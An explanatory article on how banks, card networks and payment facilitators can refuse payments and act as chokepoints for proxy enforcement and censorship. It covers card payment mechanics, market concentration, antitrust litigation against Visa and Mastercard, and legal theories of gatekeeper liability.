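# Payment intermediaries as chokepoints for proxy enforcement and censorship

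## How a card payment works and who can refuse it

A payment intermediary is any firm that stands between a payer and a payee, such as a bank, a card network (Visa or Mastercard, for example), a processor or a payment app. A card payment usually involves several of these firms and goes through only if each of them allows it. Americans made about 157 billion debit and credit card payments in 2021, worth about $9.4 trillion, according to Federal Reserve figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024).

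Any of those companies can also refuse a payment. Usually the reason is routine, such as an expired card or an empty account. But sometimes a payment intermediary turns a customer away because somebody else (a legislature, an official, a campaign group, a larger firm) wants that customer's activity to stop. Proxy enforcement means enforcing a rule through a private firm instead of acting against the person whose conduct the rule concerns. For example, a government uses proxy enforcement when it orders banks to block payments to unlicensed online casinos instead of prosecuting the casinos. When the target is speech, the same method is called proxy censorship. Neither term implies that the rule is bad or that anybody has broken the law in applying it.

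Payment companies earn their fees on payments that go through, so it is strange that they end up enforcing rules that other people made. Any explanation depends on who can refuse what, which a single purchase is enough to show.

### The parties to a $100 purchase

Suppose a buyer spends $100 on a boxed set of comics that a small publisher sells through an online marketplace, the platform. The buyer deals with one financial firm, the issuer, which is the bank that gave the buyer the card. The publisher relies on a longer chain of firms. The platform leaves payments to a payment facilitator, a firm such as Stripe or PayPal that signs up many sellers under its own arrangement with an acquirer, the bank that accepts card payments on sellers' behalf. The card network sets the rules and carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer.

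The industry calls this a four-party system, counting the buyer, the issuer, the acquirer and the seller but not the network, whose role is limited. The network issues no cards and lends no money, according to Visa's annual report (2025). Mastercard also does not sign contracts with the shops that accept its cards, according to *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a paper based on a briefing that Mastercard executives gave to Federal Reserve analysts. Shops have less capital than banks and no bank supervisor, so Mastercard prefers to have a regulated bank sponsor each one. That bank is responsible to Mastercard for its own debts and those of its agents, and for their compliance with the network's rules. Mastercard's rules therefore reach the comics publisher through its acquirer and, in this example, also through the facilitator.

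Some acquirers are not banks, and TSG, a payments consultancy, notes that these need a partner bank to reach the networks. The partner bank is another firm that can refuse. American Express, by contrast, fills three positions in the chain by acting as network, issuer and acquirer.

### Authorisation

Authorisation is the step in which the issuer promises to pay or declines. It starts when the buyer clicks and takes a second or two, and no money moves in that time.

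The platform can refuse first, before any buyer tries to pay, by taking down the listing or closing the publisher's shop under its own terms. Once the buyer enters a card number, the request goes to the facilitator, which runs it through a fraud filter. The seller can also refuse a payment at this stage. Stripe, for example, lets its users keep block lists and rejects any payment that matches an entry.

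The request next goes to the acquirer, the seller's bank, which can decline it. Stripe's *A complete list of card decline codes* lists these declines separately from those by the buyer's bank. If the acquirer has no objection, it passes the request to the network, which uses the opening digits of the card number to identify the issuing bank and forward the request there. The network may also score the payment for fraud on the way, a service that Mastercard's *Form 10-K* (2026) describes. The network's greater power is deciding which banks may take part at all. Mastercard's *Regulatory Overview* refers to rule 1.13 for the grounds on which the company ends a participant's membership.

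The issuer makes the last decision. Its computers check that the card is genuine, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it holds enough money or credit for the purchase. For an online sale, the three-digit code on the back of the card often replaces the signature. The issuer may also check whether the seller belongs to a blocked category, according to Barking Iguana's *How Payments Work*, a software developer's explainer. So a bank can refuse the $100 payment because of what the publisher sells, even if the buyer has the money.

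When a payment is declined, the publisher sees a short code that is often uninformative. Some codes are clear, such as those for a wrong card number or expiry date. Code 03, listed as "invalid merchant" in Stripe's *A complete list of card decline codes*, at least points to the seller's side. But code 05, "do not honour", means that the issuer has refused without giving a specific reason, according to Stripe's *Credit card declines*. Some of the vagueness is deliberate. If the holder has reported the card lost, Stripe tells the seller but asks it to show the buyer only a generic decline, because the buyer may be the thief. The seller can also receive a generic decline. WeGive's *Stripe Decline Codes*, a help page for charities that collect donations through Stripe, says this means either an unknown reason or a block by Stripe's own fraud filter. A publisher with an unusual number of failed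 sales may therefore be unable to tell whether a bank objects to its books or its customers are short of money.

### Clearing and settlement

Suppose the issuer approves. The publisher now has a promise, and two more stages turn it into money.

Clearing is the exchange of records. The facilitator gathers the day's approved sales into a batch and sends them to the acquirer, which submits them to the network. The network sorts the records by issuer, tells each bank what its cardholders have spent, and works out what every bank owes or is due. There is little room for refusal at this point. Herbst-Murphy reports that Mastercard's rules oblige the issuer to honour the sale if the records arrive on time.

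Settlement is the movement of money between the banks. Each bank pays or receives one net sum for the whole day's business, which includes the $100 for the comics. Sample rates in the Congressional Research Service's *Merchant Discount, Interchange, and Other Transaction Fees* (2021) show how the $100 might be divided. The issuer keeps an interchange fee of 2.3 percent plus 10 cents, or $2.40, and passes on the remaining $97.60. The network charges 14 cents. If the seller's total fee is 3 percent, 46 cents remain for the firms that process the payment on the seller's side, and the publisher receives $97, minus any commission the platform takes.

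In the last step, the acquirer pays the seller. Mastercard guarantees many of the payments that issuers owe to acquirers, but it does not guarantee this one. The seller's contract sets its terms, including the timing. Most sellers had their money within 24 hours when Herbst-Murphy wrote, but an acquirer or facilitator whose contract allows it to hold funds can do so even after the buyer has paid and the comics have shipped. A bank further along the chain can also refuse the payout. In 2021 the chief executive of OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, complained that Bank of New York Mellon had "flagged and rejected" every wire transfer connected to the company, which made it hard to pay the people who produce its content. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts the episode in Techdirt's *Bankers As Content Moderators*.

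A payment can be reversed even after it settles. A buyer who never receives the comics, or who finds them defective or not as described, can ask the issuer for a chargeback, a forced reversal of the payment. If the buyer wins the dispute, the network takes the $100 from the acquirer and gives it to the issuer. The acquirer then tries to recover the money from the seller's side, but if the seller has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss. TSYS, a company that processes payments for issuers, put chargebacks at half of one percent of American card spending in 2008, or about $15 billion. To limit their losses, acquirers investigate sellers before sponsoring them, and can turn a seller down before it submits any payment for approval.

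### Four kinds of refusal

People tend to use "debanking" for several different events, which differ in who decides and in what the customer can still do afterwards.

Declining a payment stops that payment. The buyer can try another card, and the publisher's next sale may go through a minute later.

Closing an account ends the customer's dealings with one firm. If the facilitator closes the publisher's account, every card payment to the publisher through that facilitator fails, whichever bank issued the card. The publisher can still apply to another firm. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, lost access to PayPal, Venmo, Square and Stripe. Techdirt reports that it eventually signed up with a processor whose founders had set it up to serve gun shops. An issuer can also close a buyer's account, and the buyer then needs a new card.

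A ban by a card network is more serious than a refusal by a facilitator or acquirer, because the seller can't get around it by switching to another one. Every acquirer reaches the network's cardholders through that network and on its terms, which can include shared blacklists. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables, Visa and Mastercard both prohibited donations to it, and no other acquirer could have restored donations on their cards. WikiLeaks could still receive money in other ways, and it became an early user of Bitcoin.

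A person is barred from banking when no bank will hold an account for them. Cards, transfers and most payment apps draw on a bank account or pay out to one, so the exclusion affects wages and rent as well as sales. One company cannot normally impose it where there are many banks. It takes a legal prohibition that binds every bank, or many separate refusals with the same effect.

### Bank transfers and payment apps

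If the buyer paid the publisher by bank transfer, no card network or acquirer would be involved, so no card rules would limit what the publisher may sell. But the buyer's bank, the publisher's bank or any bank in between could still refuse the transfer. The OnlyFans payouts were wire transfers that failed at a bank in this kind of chain.

Most payments through an app still depend on banks or card networks. Mann (2004), in *Regulating Internet Payment Intermediaries*, an early legal study of PayPal and its rivals, observed that such services "piggyback" on the older systems. The buyer puts money into the app from a card or a bank account, the app moves it to the recipient, and the recipient withdraws it to a bank. The firms that handle the card payment or bank transfer at either end can still refuse it, and so can the app's operator. But if the buyer already has enough money in the app and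 the publisher leaves the payment there, only the app's operator has to agree to it.

### Why refusal upstream reaches more people

In a payment chain, "upstream" means towards the firms that a seller's providers depend on. The publisher depends on the platform, the platform on the facilitator, the facilitator on the acquirer, and the acquirer on the network.

If the platform objects to the comics and removes them, the publisher loses one place to sell them. If the facilitator objects and drops the platform, every seller on the marketplace loses card payments there, including those who sell cookbooks. If the acquirer drops the facilitator, all the other platforms and shops that the facilitator has signed up are affected too. An upstream firm can instead tell the firm below it to remove the publisher, or everything of that kind, and keep the rest. OnlyFans, which was then paying more than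 a million creators over $300 million a month, announced a ban on pornography in August 2021 and gave the banks' refusals as its reason. It withdrew the ban after its users protested.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes the same pattern in web hosting. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a parody website taken down, and the site's host resisted. The host's internet provider, Hurricane Electric, then cut off the host altogether, temporarily taking hundreds of unrelated websites offline.

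Issuers are the exception, because each handles only its own cardholders' payments. Visa counts nearly 14,500 financial institutions among its clients, and if one issuer refuses to pay the comics publisher, the publisher loses only that bank's cardholders. A refusal by the publisher's acquirer stops payments from every issuer's customers until the publisher finds another acquirer, and a bar by the network stops them for as long as it lasts. A chokepoint is a point in a network that most traffic must cross, so whoever controls it can stop a chosen user. Whether a firm is one depends on how much of the seller's trade must pass through it and how easily the seller can find another way.

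## Why payments concentrate in a few firms

A seller banned by Visa or Mastercard has few other networks to turn to. Even if every firm behaved well, a shared network would save banks a great deal of work, and buyers and sellers would each prefer the network that the other side already uses. In two long-running lawsuits, the US Justice Department and a class of American merchants allege that contracts and network rules have also held back competition.

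### The saving from a hub

Suppose 100 banks want to let their customers pay one another. If the banks connect directly, each needs links to the 99 others. Counting each link once, that makes 100 × 99 ÷ 2, or 4,950 links. If every bank connects to a single hub instead, 100 links are enough. A 101st bank would need 100 new links to connect directly to the others, but only one to join the hub.

Two banks that exchange card payments must agree on a message format, a fee, a settlement timetable and a way to resolve disputes. A hub such as Visa replaces these separate agreements with one set of rules. Without it, Visa's nearly 14,500 client institutions would need about 105 million agreements to link every pair directly.

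The small number of hubs has more to do with the people who pay and get paid than with the number of links saved. Even if each of the 100 banks joined five hubs, they would need only 500 links, about a tenth of the 4,950 needed to connect every pair directly.

### Buyers and sellers attract each other

Card networks operate in a two-sided market, meaning they must attract two groups that need each other. Buyers want cards that sellers accept, and sellers accept cards that buyers hold. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole analysed such markets in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003).

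It is very hard for a new card network to enter the market because a card works only when the buyer holds it and the seller accepts it. Suppose a tenth of buyers hold the new network's card and a tenth of sellers accept it. If buyers and sellers meet at random, the card works for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of purchases. An established network with nine-tenths of each group covers 81 percent. The new network has a ninth as many members on each side but can handle only an eighty-first as many purchases, so neither buyers nor sellers have much reason to join it. They tend to join the network that already has the most members, a pattern network scientists call preferential attachment.

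Rochet and Tirole's model also explains why card fees fall so heavily on sellers. The network charges the buyer's side a price p<sub>B</sub> and the seller's side a price p<sub>S</sub> for each transaction, which costs the network c to handle. If D<sub>B</sub> and D<sub>S</sub> stand for each side's demand at its own price, the number of transactions is D<sub>B</sub> × D<sub>S</sub>, and the network's profit is:

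(p<sub>B</sub> + p<sub>S</sub> − c) × D<sub>B</sub>(p<sub>B</sub>) × D<sub>S</sub>(p<sub>S</sub>)

In an ordinary market only the total price would matter, but in a payment network the split between buyer and seller matters too. On a $100 purchase, a network could charge each side $1, or charge the seller $3 and give the buyer $1 back. It collects $2 either way, but the second split produces more payments if the reward draws in many buyers and few sellers drop out. Card systems work much like the second split. Issuers fund cashback and air miles with part of the interchange that sellers pay them.

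Sellers put up with this because many buyers prefer a particular card and may shop elsewhere if a seller does not accept it. A seller could refuse the most expensive network's cards if every buyer carried cards from several networks and did not care which one to use. Instead, sellers join every large network, and each network is the only way to take card payments from customers who use no other network's cards.

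### How concentrated the card market is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The Supreme Court's opinion in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) gives the 2013 shares of all four American credit card networks: Visa 45 percent, American Express 26.4, Mastercard 23.3 and Discover 5.3. The index for these shares is 2,025 + 697 + 543 + 28, or about 3,293, roughly what three equal firms would score. Approximate recent shares of 52 percent for Visa, 24 for Mastercard, 20 for American Express and 4 for Discover would raise it to about 3,700.

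Debit is even more concentrated. According to the Justice Department's 2024 complaint, Visa handles more than 60 percent of American debit transactions and Mastercard less than 25 percent. Visa's share alone adds more than 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

In Europe, concentration varies by country. According to a 2025 European Central Bank report, international card networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, handled 61 percent of euro-area card payments in 2022. Thirteen euro-area countries had no national card scheme. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator puts Visa and Mastercard's combined share of British card payments at about 99 percent, which implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,900 however the two divide it.

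### The Justice Department's case against Visa

The Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, under President Biden, accusing it of illegally keeping a monopoly over debit networks. The Trump administration has continued the case, according to Payments Dive, a trade publication.

Rules issued under the Durbin Amendment, a 2010 law, require each debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, so that a seller can send a payment over the cheaper one. According to the complaint, Visa undermined that choice with contracts that give sellers and their acquirers a discount only if they send all or nearly all of their eligible debit payments through Visa. A seller that sends too many elsewhere pays higher fees on the payments that still have to go through Visa.

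An invented example shows how this could shut out a cheaper rival. A shop takes 100 debit payments, of which 60 can run only on Visa and 40 could run on a competitor. Visa charges 20 cents a payment, or 15 cents if it gets all 100. The competitor charges 10 cents. If the shop sends every payment through Visa, it pays $15. If it moves the 40 payments, it pays Visa $12 and the competitor $4, or $16 in total. The competitor loses the business even though it charges a third less than Visa's discounted price. It would have to charge less than 7.5 cents to win.

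The complaint also alleges that Visa gave technology companies, including Apple, PayPal and Square, money or better terms in return for not building rival payment systems. A firm with a popular phone or app already has buyers, so it is better placed than most newcomers, which must attract buyers and sellers at the same time.

Visa denies that it has an illegal monopoly. Payments Dive reports that, in its formal answer, the company said it had legitimate business reasons for its conduct, including the need to respond to the Durbin Amendment, and that the benefits to competition outweighed any harm. Volume discounts are common, and many lower prices. The dispute is over whether Visa's discounts win business through lower prices or by making it expensive to leave, and the answer depends on how many payments have no other route.

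In June 2025, Judge John Koeltl denied Visa's request to dismiss the case, rejecting Visa's arguments about its discounts, its deals with possible competitors and the definition of the market, according to Law360's *United States Of America v. Visa Inc* (2024). The ruling let the government try to prove its claims but did not decide them. In August 2026, a magistrate judge gave the parties until 29 January 2027 to finish exchanging evidence. The court has set no trial date, but Payments Dive expects a trial in 2028. Merchants are pursuing a parallel class action over debit fees and filed a revised complaint in February 2026, according to *In re Visa Debit Card Antitrust Litigation*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms bringing the class action.

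### The merchants' case over interchange

In an older dispute over credit cards, merchants accused Visa, Mastercard and large banks in 2005 of conspiring to keep interchange fees high. These fees rose from $25.6 billion in 2009 to $118.8 billion in 2025, according to figures from the Merchants Payments Coalition, a retailers' lobby group, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge's approval* (2026). The average fee was 2.36 percent of the purchase.

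The merchants mainly challenge a rule known as Honor All Cards. It requires a shop that takes any Visa credit card to take every Visa credit card, whichever bank issued it and however high the fee. An issuer's sales therefore don't depend on the fee it charges. The merchants say other rules stopped shops from using surcharges or other means to steer customers to cheaper cards.

A judge rejected a $30 billion settlement in June 2024 as too small. The parties announced a revised one in November 2025, and Judge Brian Cogan gave it preliminary approval on 9 June 2026. Its reported value of $38 billion is an estimate, by economists working for the merchants' side, of what merchants would save through 2031. Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Amped-Up Swipe-Fee Deal Wins Judge's Nod* (2026) uses a figure of more than $200 billion. Merchants would receive no cash and could not opt out (Levine, *Visa,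 Mastercard Swipe-Fee Settlement*, 2026).

Under the settlement, the networks would cut average credit interchange by 0.1 percentage points for five years, or 10 cents on the $100 comics set. This would save merchants about $5 billion a year, or 4 percent of the interchange they pay, based on the roughly $5 trillion of purchases that $118.8 billion in interchange implies at the average fee. The settlement would also cap the rate on standard consumer cards at 1.25 percent for eight years and give merchants more freedom to add surcharges.

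The acceptance rules would change more than the fees would. Visa (2026) lists three categories of credit card: commercial, premium consumer and standard consumer. A shop could accept some categories and refuse others, and could choose differently for Visa and Mastercard. But Levine notes that it might still have to accept every bank's cards within a category. In that case, a shop that took premium cards could not refuse those from the bank whose premium cards cost it most.

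Many large retailers find the Visa and Mastercard swipe fee settlement inadequate. Customers like premium cards, which pay rewards. Opponents say merchants would either keep overpaying to accept these cards or lose sales by refusing them (Stempel, *US judge OKs Visa, Mastercard $38 billion swipe fee settlement*). Four consumer and small-business groups also asked the court to reject the deal. Writing for one of them, Dougherty (2026) says in *The Secret Monopoly Making Everything More Expensive* that the settlement would endorse a duopoly.

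Cogan gave two main reasons for letting the settlement proceed. According to Payments Dive, he called the new acceptance rights "arguably, the central relief" and said a merchant's choice to keep taking every card would be a sign of competition. He also doubted that the merchants would do better at trial, where they would have to prove harm to competition in the market as a whole. His first reason is weaker if shops keep taking premium cards only because refusing them would drive away too many customers.

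Cogan ended a hearing on 16 November 2026 without announcing a decision on final approval, according to Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement*. The court had received more than a thousand objections, including some from Walmart and the National Retail Federation. That is fewer than one for every 10,000 merchants in the class of 12 million, but some objectors are trade groups that represent many merchants. The case could go to trial in 2027 if Cogan rejects the settlement. Opponents have promised to appeal if he approves it, and analysts think the new terms might not take effect until 2029, according to Adams (2026), in *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants*.

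Another suit began in September 2026, when a San Diego pizzeria filed a proposed class action against the networks and several large banks over much the same rules (Rizzi, 2026, *Visa, Mastercard, Major Banks Facing New Litigation Over 'Anticompetitive' Merchant Credit Card Transaction Fees*).

### Power over price and power to exclude

Both lawsuits are about what sellers pay. A firm has power over price if it can raise its fees without losing much business. Visa earned $20.1 billion on net revenue of $40.0 billion in its 2025 financial year, which is at least consistent with such power. Dougherty treats margins of this size as evidence that the networks extract money from merchants. But most of the $118.8 billion is interchange, which goes to the issuers rather than to Visa or Mastercard. A high margin might also partly reflect the low cost of carrying one more payment once a network is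 built.

The power to exclude is the ability to stop a particular seller from trading, and a firm can have it without charging high prices. If a regulator cut card fees to cost, Visa could still ban the comics publisher. A firm can also overcharge without being able to exclude anyone, like the owner of a toll bridge who is legally required to let every car cross.

Both powers come from a lack of alternatives, but power over price depends on how many sellers would leave if fees rose, while power to exclude depends on how much of one seller's income would disappear if the network cut it off. Given the approximate recent shares above, a seller barred by Visa alone would lose access to about half of American credit card spending, minus whatever its customers moved to other cards. If Mastercard barred it as well, the figure would be about three-quarters.

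The interchange settlement would loosen the Honor All Cards rule, which obliges sellers to accept cards, so that a shop could refuse a premium card. No matching rule obliges a network to accept every lawful seller, and none of the settlement terms that Visa lists would create one. Being allowed to refuse some cards would not help a seller that has no card access.

### Whether a second network would take a seller the first refuses

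There are reasons to doubt that Mastercard would welcome a seller that Visa has banned, even though the two compete. In most industries, a customer that one firm turns away is an opportunity for its rival.

Networks have little to gain from any one small seller. Suppose the comics publisher sells $1 million worth of books a year by card, and serving it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a scandal or lawsuit that would cost the network $5 million. At the 14 cents per $100 in the earlier example, the network earns $1,400 a year from the publisher. The expected cost is $5,000, so the network does better to refuse. At the same odds, the publisher would need card sales of about $3.6 million a year for the network to break even. These numbers are invented, but the comparison is realistic.

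The other network charges similar fees, deals with many of the same banks, and faces the same laws and press scrutiny. If it makes the same calculation, it will refuse too, even if the two companies never discuss it. The two networks' matching bans on donations to WikiLeaks therefore do not by themselves show that they coordinated.

If one network refuses to serve a seller, the other could pick up the lost sales, but it would also become the only remaining target for critics. Those sales are probably worth little, because people rarely choose a credit card for the sake of one shop, though a very large seller might be an exception.

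Antitrust law offers the seller little help. A conspiracy claim requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint needs more than parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy. Two firms that independently refuse the same seller have generally not broken the law against conspiracies, even if the seller is harmed as much as if they had coordinated.

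Competition helps excluded sellers more at the lower levels of the chain. A processor with few mainstream customers to lose can specialise in unpopular customers, as the one that took on Gab did. A card network can't easily do the same because sellers have no reason to join until it has millions of ordinary cardholders.

### Whether lower fees or more networks would weaken exclusion

Lower fees would help most merchants but might slightly hurt disfavoured ones. If the network in the example earned 10 cents per $100 instead of 14, the publisher would need annual sales of $5 million, rather than $3.6 million, to be worth the risk. A firm can sometimes afford to keep a risky seller by charging it more, which a strict price cap would prevent. The settlement cuts interchange by a tenth of a percentage point, so any such effect would fall first on issuers and would probably be small.

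More networks would help sellers if the networks made decisions for different reasons. Suppose each network has a 50 percent chance of refusing a given seller. If their decisions are independent, two networks both refuse 25 percent of the time, and five all refuse about 3 percent of the time. But if all five respond to the same law or campaign, they may all make the same decision, which would keep the seller's chance of being shut out at 50 percent. A national payment system might decide differently from the two big networks, but it could also be subject to a government that wants the seller shut out.

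A new network would also have to reach enough of the seller's customers. American Express and Discover are already alternatives to Visa and Mastercard, but together they carry only about a quarter of American credit card spending.

Most debit cards already work on at least two networks, and a government victory over Visa could strengthen the smaller ones. That might help a seller that only Visa has banned, provided an acquirer will still connect it to another network. It would not help a seller that no acquirer will take, or one that the buyer's bank objects to, because a payment on any network still needs both the acquirer and the buyer's bank.

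## Why lawmakers place enforcement duties on payment companies

Sellers have few ways around Visa and Mastercard, so a government that wants to stop a seller can often do it through them. Even if a casino in Antigua ignores an American court, the banks that issue cards to its American customers have to obey. Years before anybody paid by card online, legal scholars worked out when a state should use a third party in this way, and later writers applied the idea to the internet. American law follows their reasoning only in part. Congress has ordered payment companies to block unlawful online gambling, but courts have been reluctant to hold them responsible for other things sellers do.

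### Kraakman's four conditions

Gatekeeper liability is a legal duty on a third party to prevent someone else's wrongdoing by withholding a service. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, had in mind people such as accountants, who can stop a client's fraud by refusing to sign the accounts. They need no police powers, because the client can't go ahead without them. Kraakman thought this kind of liability would work under four conditions:

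1. The misconduct is serious, and practical penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer might turn.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

For a card network, whether the first condition holds depends on the seller. It holds for an unlicensed casino with no staff or property in the country whose laws it breaks. It is doubtful for the comics publisher, which has an address and a bank account, so a prosecutor who thinks the publisher has broken the law can charge it directly. If the comics are legal, there is no misconduct, and the theory gives no reason to involve the network.

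The second condition depends on who is harmed. Chargebacks already give acquirers a reason to watch for sellers who cheat their buyers. But a shopper who wanted a fake Gucci bag and received one has nothing to dispute. The harm falls on Gucci, which is not a party to the sale, and the payment companies earn their usual fees. They still have some reason to care, such as their reputations. MacCarthy, a former senior vice president for public policy at Visa, writes in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters* (2010) that both networks' rulebooks already banned illegal transactions in 2008.

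Card networks meet the third condition better than accountants do. A company whose accountant refuses to sign can look for another, but a seller that Visa and Mastercard both bar can't easily replace them. Some sellers still get around a ban by disguising what they sell or by taking bank transfers or cryptocurrency. A network may also be slow to drop a seller that brings in a lot of fees.

The fourth condition is the most doubtful. An authorisation request carries the amount, the seller's identity and a code for its line of business, but it does not show whether a handbag is genuine or a website has licensed its photographs. The network could not afford to check, because a reviewer paid $30 an hour costs 50 cents a minute, more than three times the 14 cents that the network earns on a $100 sale. A card network is therefore good at stopping sellers but usually needs somebody else to identify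 them.

### The least-cost avoider

Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley argued in 2005 that the law should consider placing responsibility on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. They thought this party was increasingly likely to be an intermediary online, because the few companies that handle a large class of transactions are easy to identify and can use computers to monitor users cheaply. The users themselves are often anonymous, which makes them hard to sue.

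Mann and Belzley considered payment companies especially useful because the industry is so concentrated. A website that loses its host can replace it more easily than it can find another way to take cards. But they doubted that intermediary liability would help much against viruses and spam, which intermediaries already had good commercial reasons to fight.

They described three forms a duty could take. Under ordinary tort liability, a victim sues the intermediary for damages and a court decides afterwards whether it did enough. Under a takedown rule, the intermediary only has to act once it receives proper notice of a wrong. Under a "hot list" rule, it must refuse to handle transactions with named parties, such as illegal casinos on a government list.

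For a payment company, hot lists, takedown rules and tort liability differ mainly in who has to find the wrongdoer. With a hot list, officials do, and a seller who objects to being listed can challenge the government's decision. A takedown rule leaves it to the person complaining, who may know the facts but may also be wrong or malicious. Tort liability leaves much of the work to the payment company, which has to guess what a jury will later consider reasonable. Hot lists suit card networks best because detecting wrongdoing is their weakest skill.

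### Large companies as enforcers

American regulators require some of the country's largest companies to police the businesses they deal with. In 2012, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered American Express to monitor independent debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices. According to *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020), such companies are stronger gatekeepers than accountants, whose clients pay them and can replace them. A company under such a duty must include a right of inspection in its contracts and must pressure or punish a business that breaks the rules. Its main punishment is to stop dealing with that business.

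The method resembles how card networks already control shops through acquirers. American Express has power over its call centres because it pays them. A network instead earns fees from a seller's payments, much as an accountant earns fees from a client, but it is harder to replace than an accountant.

Van Loo considers the arrangement too new and too little studied to judge. He warns that regulators can create these duties without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule, and that courts are unlikely to overturn them. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (2020), also by Van Loo, finds similar duties in environmental, employment and discrimination law.

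Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, make a broader economic case for holding technology platforms such as Amazon and Facebook liable for what their users do. American law largely protects platforms from such claims because lawmakers feared that liability would discourage innovation, and assumed that platforms had enough commercial reason to keep bad actors out. Spier and Van Loo reject that assumption. A platform may profit from a harmful user, many victims are not its customers, and the user often has too little money to pay damages. Automated monitoring has also made prevention cheaper. Spier and Van Loo take the risk to innovation seriously but think it should affect the design of liability. For instance, a court could hold a platform liable only when it was at fault, or could limit the damages.

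Much of this applies to payment companies too. They earn fees on harmful sales and often have no dealings with the victims. But they are less able to monitor what is sold. Amazon can read a product listing and Facebook can read a post, but a card network's own messages contain neither. Software that searches sellers' websites helps, but whether an image is licensed may depend on a contract that no website displays.

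Liability would give networks another reason to drop small sellers, whose fees don't justify much risk. A fault-based rule would make this less likely, provided networks could tell in advance what counts as fault.

### MacCarthy's objection

MacCarthy accepts that payment companies should keep illegal transactions off their systems, but he thinks the law should not make them liable just because they can do so at the lowest cost. He would first ask whether the market has failed, whether the benefits of liability exceed the costs, and whether it is fair to make the intermediary pay.

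His argument about market failure comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose pirates sell scans of the publisher's comics, costing the publisher $100,000 a year. The publisher could stop them for $80,000, and the card network could do it for $60,000. If the law makes the network liable, the network spends the $60,000. If it doesn't, the publisher can pay the network between $60,000 and $80,000 to do the same work. The pirates lose their card payments either way, and the law affects only who pays for the enforcement.

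Who is liable affects efficiency when bargaining is difficult. If negotiating would cost the two sides more than $20,000, they will not make a deal, and the publisher will spend $80,000 on a job that the network could have done for $60,000. Thousands of small publishers would each face that problem.

MacCarthy applies this reasoning to the jeweller Tiffany, which sued eBay over counterfeits after asking it to screen sellers more closely. Tiffany could have offered to pay for the screening. The two companies talked for years without agreeing on a price, and he takes this as a sign that the work would have cost more than it was worth to Tiffany. This is weak evidence, because Tiffany had little reason to pay for something it hoped a court would make eBay provide for free. MacCarthy mentions in a footnote that wronged parties may be waiting for the law to change. His approach also works badly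 for the gravest harms, because victims such as children in abusive videos can't negotiate with Visa.

MacCarthy's demand to count all the costs is more persuasive. Suppose the network spends $60,000 to stop the pirates but also wrongly blocks honest sellers, who lose $70,000 in profits. The network is still the cheapest enforcer, but the total cost of $130,000 exceeds the $100,000 of harm it prevents. The least-cost test identifies who should act if somebody must, but it doesn't establish whether anybody should act at all. Mann and Belzley would probably agree, since they too told policymakers to consider the cost to innocent users. They disagree with MacCarthy more about where to begin than about which costs to count.

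Fairness is harder to measure. Networks can recover the cost of policing through fees, so a bakery may help pay to protect Gucci's trademark. Some people will find that unfair even if it is the cheapest way to stop counterfeiting.

### The duty to block gambling payments

Congress placed a direct duty on payment companies in the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006. The act bars gambling businesses from accepting card payments, electronic transfers or cheques for unlawful online bets. It also directed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules requiring payment systems to identify and block such payments or otherwise prevent them. The regulators issued the rules in 2008, and companies had to comply by June 2010.

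The rules describe one acceptable procedure for card networks. The acquirer first checks a new seller's line of business. Each authorisation request then carries a code for that business (7995 for betting), so the network or the issuer can decline the payment automatically. The network also tests whether sellers are using the right codes and looks for suspicious payment patterns. A bank can comply by following the network's procedures instead of inventing its own.

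Code 7995 lets the issuer identify a payment as a bet, but not determine whether the bet is legal where the gambler is. The act relies on other federal and state laws to define which bets are unlawful, and it exempts some activities, including certain fantasy sports and some bets made entirely within a state that permits them. Payment companies must therefore block payments for illegal bets without a government list of illegal sites. Such a list would have helped, but the regulators declined to compile one, partly because operators could easily change their names.

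Only regulators can enforce the duty, so a gambler's family can't use the act to sue a bank for letting a payment through. The act protects a company that blocks a payment it reasonably believes is unlawful, and it sets no penalty for blocking a lawful one. This gives companies a reason to block too many payments.

Congress was more lenient with internet companies than with payment companies. MacCarthy notes that the same act limits the liability of internet access and online service providers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 similarly shields internet providers, website hosts and search engines from damages for their users' copyright infringements if they meet certain conditions, such as removing users who repeatedly infringe. It does not shield payment companies. Douglas (2017), in *PayPal is New Money*, thinks Congress probably never expected anyone to sue payment companies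 for copyright infringement, and proposes a similar protection for them.

### Perfect 10 and Gucci

Perfect 10, a publisher of erotic photographs, sent Visa, Mastercard and some banks notices identifying websites in several countries that it said were selling stolen copies of its pictures. When the companies kept processing the sites' payments, Perfect 10 sued them. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a federal appeals court in California voted two to one to uphold the dismissal of the case.

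A company could be liable for another party's infringement in two ways. It committed contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and either encouraged or materially contributed to it. It was vicariously liable if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement.

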